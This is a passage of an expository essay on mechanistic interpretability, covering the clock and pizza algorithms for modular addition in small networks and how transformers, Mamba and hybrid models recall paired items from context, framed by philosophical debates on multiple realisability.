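> Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

In both formulas the last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends only on the difference between a and b. When this factor is close to zero, all candidates get nearly the same score, and slight inaccuracies elsewhere in the network can determine the answer.

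Networks compensate by using several frequencies and adding up the scores, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not so on another. For example, with n = 59 and the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17, where the extra factor is 0.03. But the factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so the scores from those two frequencies can determine the answer. This does not work on a dial of 12 numbers, because 0 and 6 are opposite at every odd frequency, and every even frequency puts c and c + 6 at the same point. Most experiments use a prime n, such as 59 or 113, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite.

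The clock also needs several frequencies, but to separate the correct answer from its neighbours. With n = 113 and a single circle at frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a small error could change the output. Waves of different frequencies all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere, so adding them widens the gap.

### From one network to a family of tasks

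Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, discovered the clock in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs was poor and rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

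When Nanda and colleagues broke down the network's weights and activations into waves, they found that its computation depended almost entirely on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of five clock formulas accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, whereas ablating all the others slightly improved it.

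Early in training, the network relied on something closer to a memorised table of the training pairs. The table and the clock give the same answers on those pairs, but only the clock works on the rest. Fodor's account of exceptions fits this case well. "Networks that answer the training pairs correctly also answer the other pairs correctly" is false of networks that have memorised the training pairs, and explaining why requires mentioning the memorising. Nanda and colleagues found that the clock formed before accuracy jumped, while the memorised answers were still present, and that the jump came as *weight decay*, a pressure in training towards smaller weights, removed those answers.

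Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The turns of a dial form the same group, and the ways of shuffling five cards form another, with 120 members. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on several groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them. The network turns each of its two inputs into a matrix (a square grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices, and scores each candidate answer by how well it matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and this is the clock algorithm.

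Every finite group has a limited number of basic matrix forms, which play the same role as the clock's frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues' main network combined shuffles of five objects, and two of the six non-trivial forms accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in its scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's error on unseen pairs by 70 percent. Networks with other seeds and designs differed in which forms they used, how many they used and when they learned them.

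Chughtai and colleagues took this as support for *weak universality*, the view that similarly trained networks follow common principles but differ more or less arbitrarily in the details. They rejected *strong universality*, the view that all such networks have the same circuits. They concluded that studying a single network is not enough to understand the others, much as Kim warned that we can't learn about nephrite from samples of jadeite.

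There is evidence against even the weaker view. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained to combine shuffles and found circuits based on *cosets*. For example, all the shuffles that move the top card to third place form one coset, and all those that move it to fourth place form another. These circuits narrow down the answer by identifying which cosets it belongs to, rather than by multiplying matrices. Two teams therefore described different algorithms for the same kind of network on the same task.

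### Switching between algorithms

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks can solve modular addition in more than one way. It compared two one-layer transformers that added correctly modulo 59. One had standard attention, in which the weight of each token depends on the input, and the other had constant attention, which gave every token the same weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The one with standard attention used the clock algorithm, since attention provides a way to multiply, while the one with constant attention used the pizza algorithm.

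Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart with two measurements. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the scores respond to small changes in the position of a and in the position of b. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two positions, so the responses should be identical, whereas in the clock algorithm each response depends on where the other number is. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37 percent with constant attention and 33.36 percent with standard attention. *Distance irrelevance* measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention. At 0.85, the difference accounts for at most 28 percent of the variance in that score.

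They also fitted both formulas to the scores that each circle of the constant-attention network produced. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance. The clock formula still accounted for about 75 percent, so a fairly good fit does not show that a network uses the corresponding algorithm.

When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall and to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as its formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the clock network answered every pair correctly, while the pizza network reached 91.4 percent according to the main text and 99.7 percent according to a footnote. The pizza network needed six circles to answer every pair correctly.

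This experiment comes close to the ideal test of Fodor's account, but the two mechanisms fail in different places only after researchers damage the networks. Both intact networks add correctly, so a strict generalisation covers them even though they work differently. The generalisation holds for the wider set of networks in the study partly because the comparison of designs included only training runs that reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out pairs.

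To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from constant to standard and the width of the layers from 32 to 512. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the other layers more capable but does little for attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

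Many networks used neither the clock nor the pizza. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines, looping three-dimensional curves and other patterns, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Some of these patterns may consist of waves, since two waves of different frequency can trace a looping curve, but it is not clear that the clock and the pizza are the only algorithms.

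Trigonometric solutions also occur outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise, learned modular addition on images by combining periodic features through the same trigonometric identities.

### Approximate remainders

Suppose that a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7 and a remainder of 10 on division by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and only 10 is on both. The *Chinese remainder theorem* guarantees exactly one such number below the product of the divisors, provided that the divisors have no common factor.

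In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are all versions of one procedure, an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The networks narrow down the answer with several overlapping sets, as in the example, but the sets need not be exact cosets.

Exact cosets appear when the frequency and the modulus have a common factor. With n = 66 and a frequency of 11, the number a lies 11a/66 = a/6 of a turn round the circle, so numbers that differ by 6 share a position. A neuron that responds to the position of 0 therefore responds to the whole coset of 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on.

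With n = 67, which is prime, no two numbers share a position. But adding 6 now moves a point 66/67 of a turn, which puts it right beside where it started. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 will respond almost as strongly to 6 and 61, a little less to 12 and 55, and so on. Numbers that lie close together on the circle in this way form an *approximate coset*, which McCracken and colleagues define as

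> {c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

where d is the step from a number to its neighbour on the circle, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of steps that the set extends in each direction. In the example, d is 61, which is the same as −6 modulo 67.

These neurons output zero unless their input is positive, so each one is active only for pairs of numbers near the peak of its wave. When active, it raises the scores of the answers in its approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the correct answer gets the highest total score.

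McCracken and colleagues tested this description on transformers and on plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. Most first-layer neurons closely matched the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Over a wide range of training settings, the network still answered every pair correctly when the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves. With n = 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

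They also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network uses m frequencies drawn at random and that each contributes the clock's cosine to the scores, so that the correct answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer then leads every wrong answer by more than δm, provided that

> m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, a probability of 0.95 and a lead of one tenth (δ = 0.1), the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. The number required grows with the logarithm of n, so 14 would be enough even for n = 1,000,000.

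The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The formula also gives six frequencies for n = 113, but Nanda and colleagues' network used five. McCracken and colleagues report that a network can succeed with one, though it rarely does because the correct answer's lead is so narrow. The theorem also leaves out the pizza's extra factor, so it guarantees the lead only for clock-like scores. A pizza network may have a smaller lead on pairs that are nearly opposite on several circles.

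In experiments with many values of n, both prime and composite, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n. The one clear exception was plain networks with a single hidden layer, which learn all the available frequencies (29 for n = 59) if they receive the numbers in a fixed code rather than as positions they can adjust in training. Adding a layer or making the positions adjustable sharply reduces the number. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, but they can state the condition, so it belongs in the scope of the claim.

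### The shape of the activations

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), denies that trained networks use the clock in the form that Zhong and colleagues described. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues considered all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together. Each pair (a, b) gives every neuron an input, and these inputs are the coordinates of one point in a space with one dimension per neuron. They asked what shape the points form when a and b run through all their values.

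They assumed, as McCracken and colleagues had found, that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. Each wave has a *phase*, which determines where its peak is. If the two phases in each neuron are equal, the points fill a flat disc, and a pair's place on the disc is the sum of its two positions on the circle, which is the pizza apart from a factor of two. If the phases are independent, the points form a *torus*, shaped like the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. The clock would put the points on a circle at this stage, because attention would already have added the angles, but their theorem rules out a circle under these assumptions.

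Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the disc in both, including the supposed clock. In each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance. They found a torus in a plain network that receives the two numbers side by side. They then trained networks of four designs (703 of each, according to their appendix) and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. In networks with either type of attention, these were mostly pairs in which a and b were equal or close, as one would expect if the phases were equal.

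The paper is good evidence that the two attention designs begin in much the same way, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm throughout. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the designs using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical, and found a distance of only 0.034 for the pairs that activate neurons most, but 0.775 for gradient symmetricity. Gradient symmetricity separates most networks with standard attention from those with constant attention, though neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements separates all of them. A few neurons in the standard-attention networks also contained a term that requires multiplication, so attention was doing at least a little of the computation that the clock algorithm uses.

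Some of the disagreement comes from describing different stages of the computation. The disc describes the input to the first layer of neurons after attention, whereas Zhong and colleagues' measurements concern the final output scores. Two networks can form the same disc and then process it differently.

### Whether the common description explains behaviour

A sceptic might say that "approximate coset" is just another name for the part of a wave above zero. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. They also first hypothesised that networks use the exact Chinese remainder theorem, then relaxed the definition of a coset when many of the learned frequencies did not fit. Researchers could avoid exceptions indefinitely if they relaxed a definition each time they found one.

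But the relaxed description still excludes some mechanisms. A memorised table can add correctly without using frequencies or overlapping sets, so "these networks use approximate remainders" is more informative than "these networks add", and it avoids Shapiro's charge that different realisers share only trivial laws. It also predicts how many frequencies networks will use when trained on a new modulus. Unlike renormalisation, however, it does not explain why the details should not matter, because McCracken and colleagues observe that networks learn waves and assume this in their theorems.

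The common description is less useful for explaining errors. To predict which pairs a network with one remaining circle will get wrong, a researcher has to know whether its scores contain the pizza algorithm's extra factor. Which pairs it gets wrong also depends on the circle's frequency, which varies from seed to seed.

Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues make this point using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. All networks that add correctly solve the same problem, including those that have memorised every pair. A description in terms of approximate remainders applies to both the clock and the pizza but not to a memorised table. The formulas for the scores distinguish the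 clock from the pizza, and a list of frequencies distinguishes one clock from another.

Polger and Shapiro's rule that realisers must differ in how they do the job does not settle which description to use, because each of these describes how a network does its job. The best choice depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Approximate remainders explain why a network can answer pairs it has never seen, and the formulas explain why it fails on nearly opposite pairs after losing most of its circles.

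### Many explanations of one network

The dispute rests on the assumption that each network has one correct mechanistic explanation, at least for a given level of detail. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could go through the possible explanations systematically.

Méloux and colleagues' main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes *exclusive or* (XOR). Its output is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They looked for explanations in two ways that researchers also use on larger networks.

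One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A study listed every possible circuit in a network and, after deleting the rest of the network, tested whether each circuit still computed XOR perfectly. 85 circuits did. The study then searched for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that every gate's value always matched its neuron's activation. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

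The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons that might carry these steps and tested them with interchange interventions. A proposed location passed only if every intervention changed the network's output in the way the algorithm predicted. They found 159 locations that passed, including some for each algorithm. They had tried only these two of the 56 ways of computing XOR that they enumerated.

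Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had only one location that passed, and none had only one reading of a circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

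The XOR network has one set of weights, and any given input produces one sequence of activations. The figure of 45,000 is the number of descriptions that pass the tests used by Méloux and colleagues, who treated two descriptions as incompatible even when they placed the same algorithm in different neurons. Many of these differences are probably unimportant. It is more serious that two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed, since researchers often use such tests to decide which algorithm a network has.

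Suppose one team finds the algorithm "A or B, but not both" in one network, and another team finds "A without B, or B without A" in a second. If both networks would pass the tests for both algorithms, these findings don't show any difference between the networks, so they don't show that XOR is multiply realised. Finding the same algorithm in two networks is also weak evidence that they work alike, because each may pass the tests for many other algorithms that the other fails. The teams would have to test every candidate algorithm on both networks before they could say much about whether the networks compute XOR in the same way.

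Zhong and colleagues' evidence is stronger than this because they fitted both formulas to the same network and one fitted much better. Removing circles then produced errors that only the pizza formula had predicted. Modular addition also leaves less room for rival explanations. A network that adds modulo 59 must give 59 scores for each of 3,481 pairs, whereas XOR has four input combinations and one output. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logic functions at once, although the number did not fall noticeably further after four functions.

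Language models perform very many tasks, which should reduce the number of acceptable explanations, but they are also vastly larger than the networks in these experiments, which should increase it. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may not have this problem, but they think anyone who believes this needs to show why. They also consider ways to narrow down the explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one in their experiments. A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for all of a network's activations and to justify leaving out any component.

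Alternatively, researchers could accept every explanation that lets them predict and control the network. This is often enough for explaining exceptions, because two explanations that predict the same output for every input and every intervention also predict the same failures. The clock and pizza formulas predict different failures. When only one circle remains, accuracy should collapse at particular differences between the inputs under the pizza formula but not under the clock formula, so an experiment can decide between them.

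## Recall from context in transformers and state-space models

Modular addition is an artificial task, but language models constantly have to reuse something from earlier in a text, such as the surname that followed "Maria" two pages ago. Researchers study this ability with a task called *associative recall*. The text lists pairs, each consisting of a *key* and a *value*, and then repeats one of the keys as a *query*. The network has to produce the value that went with it:

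> A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

Researchers pair the keys and values at random in each text, so a network cannot memorise that C goes with 3. Researchers often claim that language models recall paired items by a mechanism called *induction*. The evidence comes mostly from transformers, and whether the claim also holds for state-space models depends partly on how one defines induction.

### The induction mechanism

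A transformer performs induction in two steps, using the circuit described earlier. In this example, one attention head records at the position of 3 that C came before it. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, matches the final C with this record and copies 3 to the output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers of attention because the position of 3 initially contains no information about C. The final C has nothing to match there until an earlier layer has moved that information.

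Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads are a main source of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), they offered six lines of evidence, including that induction heads appear in training just when in-context learning suddenly improves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that ablating the heads impaired in-context learning in small attention-only models, but that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. So even for transformers, the two-step account fits small networks best.

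### Where each network stores the key

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained two-layer networks of seven architectures from scratch. The 100,032 training texts each contained 32 pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. One architecture used standard attention, and the other six were alternatives that need less computation. Arora and colleagues group these six together as state-space models, although some rely mainly on convolutions (weighted sums of neighbouring tokens). They tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights, and kept the best network for each architecture and width.

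The researchers used interchange interventions to find out how the networks did the task. They first corrupted the text by replacing the earlier C with another key, which removed the information needed for the answer. They then ran the network on the corrupted text and, between the first and second layers, replaced the activation at one position with the activation from the intact text. If this restores the right answer, that position contains the missing information at that stage.

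- **Restoring the value (3) works** if the first layer has already moved information about C to the position of 3, as induction requires.
- **Restoring the query (the final C) works** if the first layer has already retrieved the answer.
- **Restoring the key (the earlier C) works** if the information is still where it started and the second layer does all the work.

The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for networks of width 256 (each token's activation consists of 256 numbers).

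| Architecture | Intact text | Key corrupted | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

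A random guess among the 32 values would be right about 3 percent of the time, so H3 learned almost nothing. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation, scored 98.9 percent at width 128.

Among the successful networks, Attention and Based recovered completely when Arora and colleagues restored the value, and hardly at all when they restored the query. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena showed the opposite pattern, which Arora and colleagues call *direct retrieval*. One smaller Mamba network, of width 32, recovered when they restored the key, so it did the task in its second layer.

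### Mamba's short convolution

Direct retrieval describes only where the answer is after the first layer. On that evidence, Mamba appears to be a counterexample to the claim that language models recall by induction, but Arora and colleagues also investigated what happens inside that layer.

Mamba's layers have two parts that move information between tokens. A *short convolution* first mixes each token with the three before it, using fixed weights. The state-space part then updates a memory that carries information over longer distances. Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with smaller convolution windows, or *kernels*. Mamba failed at the task with a kernel of 1, which covers only the current token, but could learn it with a kernel of 2, which also covers the previous token. The Based architecture also failed without its short convolution.

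They then repeated the interventions inside Mamba's layers, restoring only the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task to any extent, the information about C appeared at the next key, F. The convolution at F can reach back to both 3 and C and combine them, and the state-space part can then retrieve 3 when C appears again. The tenth network moved the information about C to 3, as a transformer does, but in its second layer. A kernel of 2 doesn't reach from F back to C, so the Mamba networks with that kernel presumably combine C and 3 somewhere else.

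Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does use induction, since it first associates the key with the value and later retrieves it. Earlier interventions had not detected this because they were applied only between layers, and Mamba completes both steps within one layer. Arora and colleagues did not analyse DeltaNet or Hyena in the same way, so it remains open whether direct retrieval in those architectures is also induction at close range. Hyena also has a short convolution but did much worse than Mamba, so a short convolution is not enough to match Mamba's performance.

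### Keys and values that are not neighbours

In ordinary text, related words are often some distance apart, and that distance varies. To complete "The chicken was eaten by" after "John had chicken and Mary had pork", a model has to connect "chicken" with "John". Copying information from the previous token is no longer enough, because other words can separate the two, as in "John had chicken" or "John decided to have chicken".

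Arora and colleagues created a task of this kind, called Associative Treecall. They generated strings from a random grammar in which each symbol except one has a parent, at varying distances, and asked the networks for the parent of a given symbol. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. The interventions mostly divided the architectures as before, except that BaseConv, which had failed with adjacent pairs, learned this task by induction.

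Mamba could also learn the new task without its convolution. At width 256, it gave the right answer a probability of 93.4 percent, slightly above Based's 92.2 percent. Restoring the value now brought back most of its performance, so the first layer was moving information about the key to the value, where the second layer could find it, as in a transformer. Mamba therefore has at least two ways to recall a paired item. Which one it learns depends on the task and on one small component, the convolution, so a claim about how Mamba recalls things needs to specify both.

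High scores on Associative Treecall are weaker evidence of recall from context than high scores on the original task, because the grammar makes some answers more likely than others and a network can learn which. When Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible query–answer pairs out of training, attention at width 256 was 95.6 percent accurate on the pairs included in training but 68.1 percent accurate on the held-out pairs. Networks with two-layer induction did not generalise better as a group than those with direct retrieval.

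### One mechanism or several

Attention, Based and Mamba all associate the key with the value and later use the query to retrieve the value. This description is more informative than "corkscrews remove corks" because it isn't true of every network that could do the task. If 3 follows C in the context, for example, a network could find the earlier C, work out its position, and read off whatever is in the next position, without ever having stored C together with 3.

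The three architectures differ when described in more detail. A transformer does the association with attention, while Based and Mamba use a convolution. Transformers and Based need a separate layer for each of the two steps, but Mamba usually needs only one layer for both. The networks therefore differ in how they do the job, so there is a good case for counting them as different realisers by Polger and Shapiro's standard.

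They also lead to differences in behaviour. When Arora and colleagues trained single-layer networks, attention and Based failed at the original task, but Mamba reached 96 percent accuracy at width 256, compared with 91 percent with two layers. Attention also needs explicit information about each token's position to tell which token came just before. Without this information, its accuracy fell from 100 to 5.6 percent, whereas the state-space models generally did better.

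"Networks that recall by induction need two layers" therefore holds for the transformers in this study but not for Mamba, if Mamba's mechanism counts as induction. This matches Fodor's account of exceptions, because explaining the exception requires mentioning the convolution, which the word "induction" leaves out. Removing layers or convolutions before training shows which mechanisms a design can learn, but it is not quite the ideal test, because only changing a trained network would show what that network depends on.

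The difference in mechanism explains much less about how well the intact networks perform. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena all showed direct retrieval, yet their results at width 256 ranged from 30 to 90 percent. DeltaNet gave the right answer a probability of 85 percent at width 64, 56 percent at width 128 and 85 percent at width 256. A wider network has more memory, so the dip at width 128 probably comes from training.

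### How training affects the comparison

Performance on recall tasks depends heavily on training. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found, across more than 3,000 training runs, that transformers learned associative recall at a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena succeeded only within a narrow range. Earlier researchers could easily have missed that range by testing a few widely spaced values. With careful tuning, Mamba solved versions of the task that had previously seemed too hard for it.

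Okpekpe and Orvieto agree with Arora and colleagues that a one-layer transformer fails at the recall task and a one-layer Mamba succeeds. Adding a short convolution to the transformer raised its accuracy from 2 to 99 percent, which supports the idea that a convolution can replace the first step of induction. But Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that a one-layer Mamba without its convolution reached 98 percent, whereas Arora and colleagues found that this model could not learn the task at all.

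Okpekpe and Orvieto used a different version of the task, which asked for several values per text and let any token be a key or a value. They trained for 50 passes through the data, compared with 16 for Arora and colleagues, and searched more finely for a good learning rate, though both teams tried a range of rates. Neither study shows which of these differences caused the results to differ.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, examined the disagreement in a preliminary study of networks with only about 29,000 parameters. They kept the memory size fixed and compared versions with and without the convolution. In a variant of DeltaNet, adding the convolution raised recall of 32 pairs from 52 to 98 percent when both versions used the same learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each version, recall was 87 percent without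 the convolution and nearly 100 percent with it, so most of the apparent benefit had come from the choice of learning rate. In a version of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, tuning barely helped. Recall without the convolution never exceeded 17 percent at any learning rate they tried, compared with 59 percent with it. The Mamba-2 result is less secure because their implementation trained worse than the official one, which reached 87 percent at the same memory size.

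The claim that Mamba needs its convolution to recall is at best a ceteris paribus generalisation, because it held in two studies and failed in a third. Nobody has yet identified which conditions make the difference.

Boesch and Wee also found a failure that looked like a firm limit of the architecture. They gave each network only four pairs, then a long stretch of irrelevant tokens, then the query. Three kinds of network with fixed memory performed at chance in all 45 runs, even at the shortest length of 64 tokens, while a transformer was always right. Memory size could not be the reason, since networks of the same kinds had recalled far more pairs when there were no irrelevant tokens.

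The cause was the training. When Boesch and Wee varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, one network went from 2 to 100 percent with no change to its architecture. This one success refutes the strict claim that the architecture cannot do the task. Varying the distance worked with seven of ten seeds, while asking more questions per text instead worked with only one. These networks read the text in both directions, but when Boesch and Wee combined the two methods, a version that read only from left to right succeeded with five of ten seeds, about as often as the two-way version. Two networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure may therefore differ in whether they can recall a distant item.

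The training schedule mattered even more with texts of 512 tokens. All six runs failed when the maximum distance grew at a fixed pace, but all six succeeded when it grew only while the network was answering well.

### Recall in models trained on ordinary text

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) looked for the same differences in small language models with about 340 million parameters. It compared a transformer with four kinds of *linear attention*, a family of architectures, including DeltaNet, that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory.

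The architectures performed almost equally well on most tokens. The transformer did better on the 1.7 percent of tokens that completed a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the text. Its advantage was largest for rare words that reappeared at least 512 tokens later after the same preceding token. For these words, the models with linear attention assigned the correct token about 43 to 59 percent of the probability that the transformer did (geometric mean). When the preceding token was different, the figure was 82 to 98 percent. Induction depends on the preceding token being the same, so one would expect a network that is better at induction to have an advantage in those cases. However, Lindqvist and Orvieto did not look for induction circuits.

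The wording of a prompt can hide the difference in recall between the architectures. In one test, researchers replaced the answer in a document and checked whether the models gave the replacement. When asked the original question, the transformer gave it 16.4 percent of the time and the best linear-attention model 14.4 percent. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8 and 60.3 percent. Someone who used only the original questions would have concluded that the two architectures recall about equally well.

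A fixed-size memory provably limits how much a network can copy, but these models recalled far less than their memory could hold. A single DeltaNet layer with as much memory as a layer of the language model, trained only on recall, retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Copying passages of ordinary text gave a similar result. After normal training, the transformer correctly predicted 95.4 percent of the tokens in the second copy of a 2,048-token passage, and DeltaNet 56 percent. A model could guess about half of those tokens from the wording alone, so DeltaNet was making little use of the first copy. After further training on copying, DeltaNet predicted 99.8 percent correctly, even with passages of 4,096 tokens.

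With longer passages, the ranking reversed. The transformer copied perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the longest passages in the copying training, but fell to 3 percent at 8,192. DeltaNet declined gradually and still scored 62 percent at 16,384. The generalisation "Transformers copy better than models with fixed memory" therefore has exceptions that depend on how the models were trained and how long the text is.

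Lindqvist and Orvieto also changed the ordinary training of the language models by repeating some sentences and giving more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. The models then matched a normally trained transformer in long-distance recall but became slightly worse at general prediction. The same changes also improve recall in transformers, so the architectures are not equal when both are trained this way.

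### The mechanism in larger models

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found that transformers and state-space models with seven to eight billion parameters retrieve information in much the same way. Its main example was MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which a model has to give the letter of the right answer. A *gather head* collects the content of each option at the last token of that option's line. An *aggregate head* then combines these summaries, giving most weight to the correct option.

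In a cut-down version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, disabling one gather head reduced the MMLU score from 66 to 24 percent, about what guessing would give. Disabling one aggregate head had nearly the same effect. Scores on other tests of general knowledge did not fall, so the model still knew the subject but could no longer find the letter of the correct answer.

Bick and colleagues found both kinds of head in two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. These heads worked less well than those in transformers because they spread their weight smoothly over many tokens instead of switching sharply between them. This could explain why the two architectures differ in accuracy despite sharing a mechanism. But the evidence from Llamba is weaker than it looks, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B and it may have inherited the mechanism from that transformer.

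Bick and colleagues thought their result conflicted with Arora and colleagues' claim that the architectures work differently, and attributed the conflict to that study's shallow networks and artificial tasks. The discovery that Mamba associates and retrieves within one layer removes part of the disagreement. The rest depends on how much detail a description of the mechanisms includes. Gathering and induction both store information at one token for a later step to retrieve, but a gather head summarises a whole answer option, whereas the first step of induction records a single preceding token.

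Mamba models trained on ordinary text also show some evidence of induction. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba's memory is in similar states at matching points of a repeated sequence, but only after more context than a transformer needs. Like a successful probe, this evidence is limited because it does not come from intervening on the model.

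### Hybrid models

Many recent language models are *hybrids* that combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. Researchers can test which part of a hybrid is responsible for recall without comparing separately trained models.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. After reading a text, a hybrid retains attention's record of every token and the state of its recurrent memory. The researchers erased one of these before asking a question. The models kept 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy at looking up items in lists and small dictionaries when they had only attention's record, but got none right when they had only the recurrent memory, even when the lists were short.

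The result was the opposite for instructions about how to reply. When the text included an instruction to answer only in French, the models usually still followed it with the recurrent memory alone, but almost never with attention's record alone. With only attention's record, they could name French as the requested language while replying in English.

Erasing half of what a model normally carries forward might cause failures simply because it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined attention's record of one text with the recurrent memory of another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer contained the value from the first text and was in the language requested by the second. This gives much stronger evidence than erasure does that the two parts carry different information, because the model produced each part by processing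 a text normally.

Other hybrids show a similar division. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled attention in two sizes of RecurrentGemma and in Jamba-Mini-1.6, and retrieval fell to zero. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the division was not quite complete. It was made from a transformer by keeping the 20 attention heads that contributed most to retrieval and converting the other 492 into state-space heads. Retrieval depended critically on 11 of the 20 attention heads, but also on 5 of the state-space heads.

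The generalisation that the recurrent part of a hybrid does not recall exact items has held so far, but it doesn't extend to recurrent networks in general. DeltaNet retrieved thousands of pairs without any attention layers. In a hybrid, attention can already recall exact items, so training probably does little to make the recurrent layers learn to do so.

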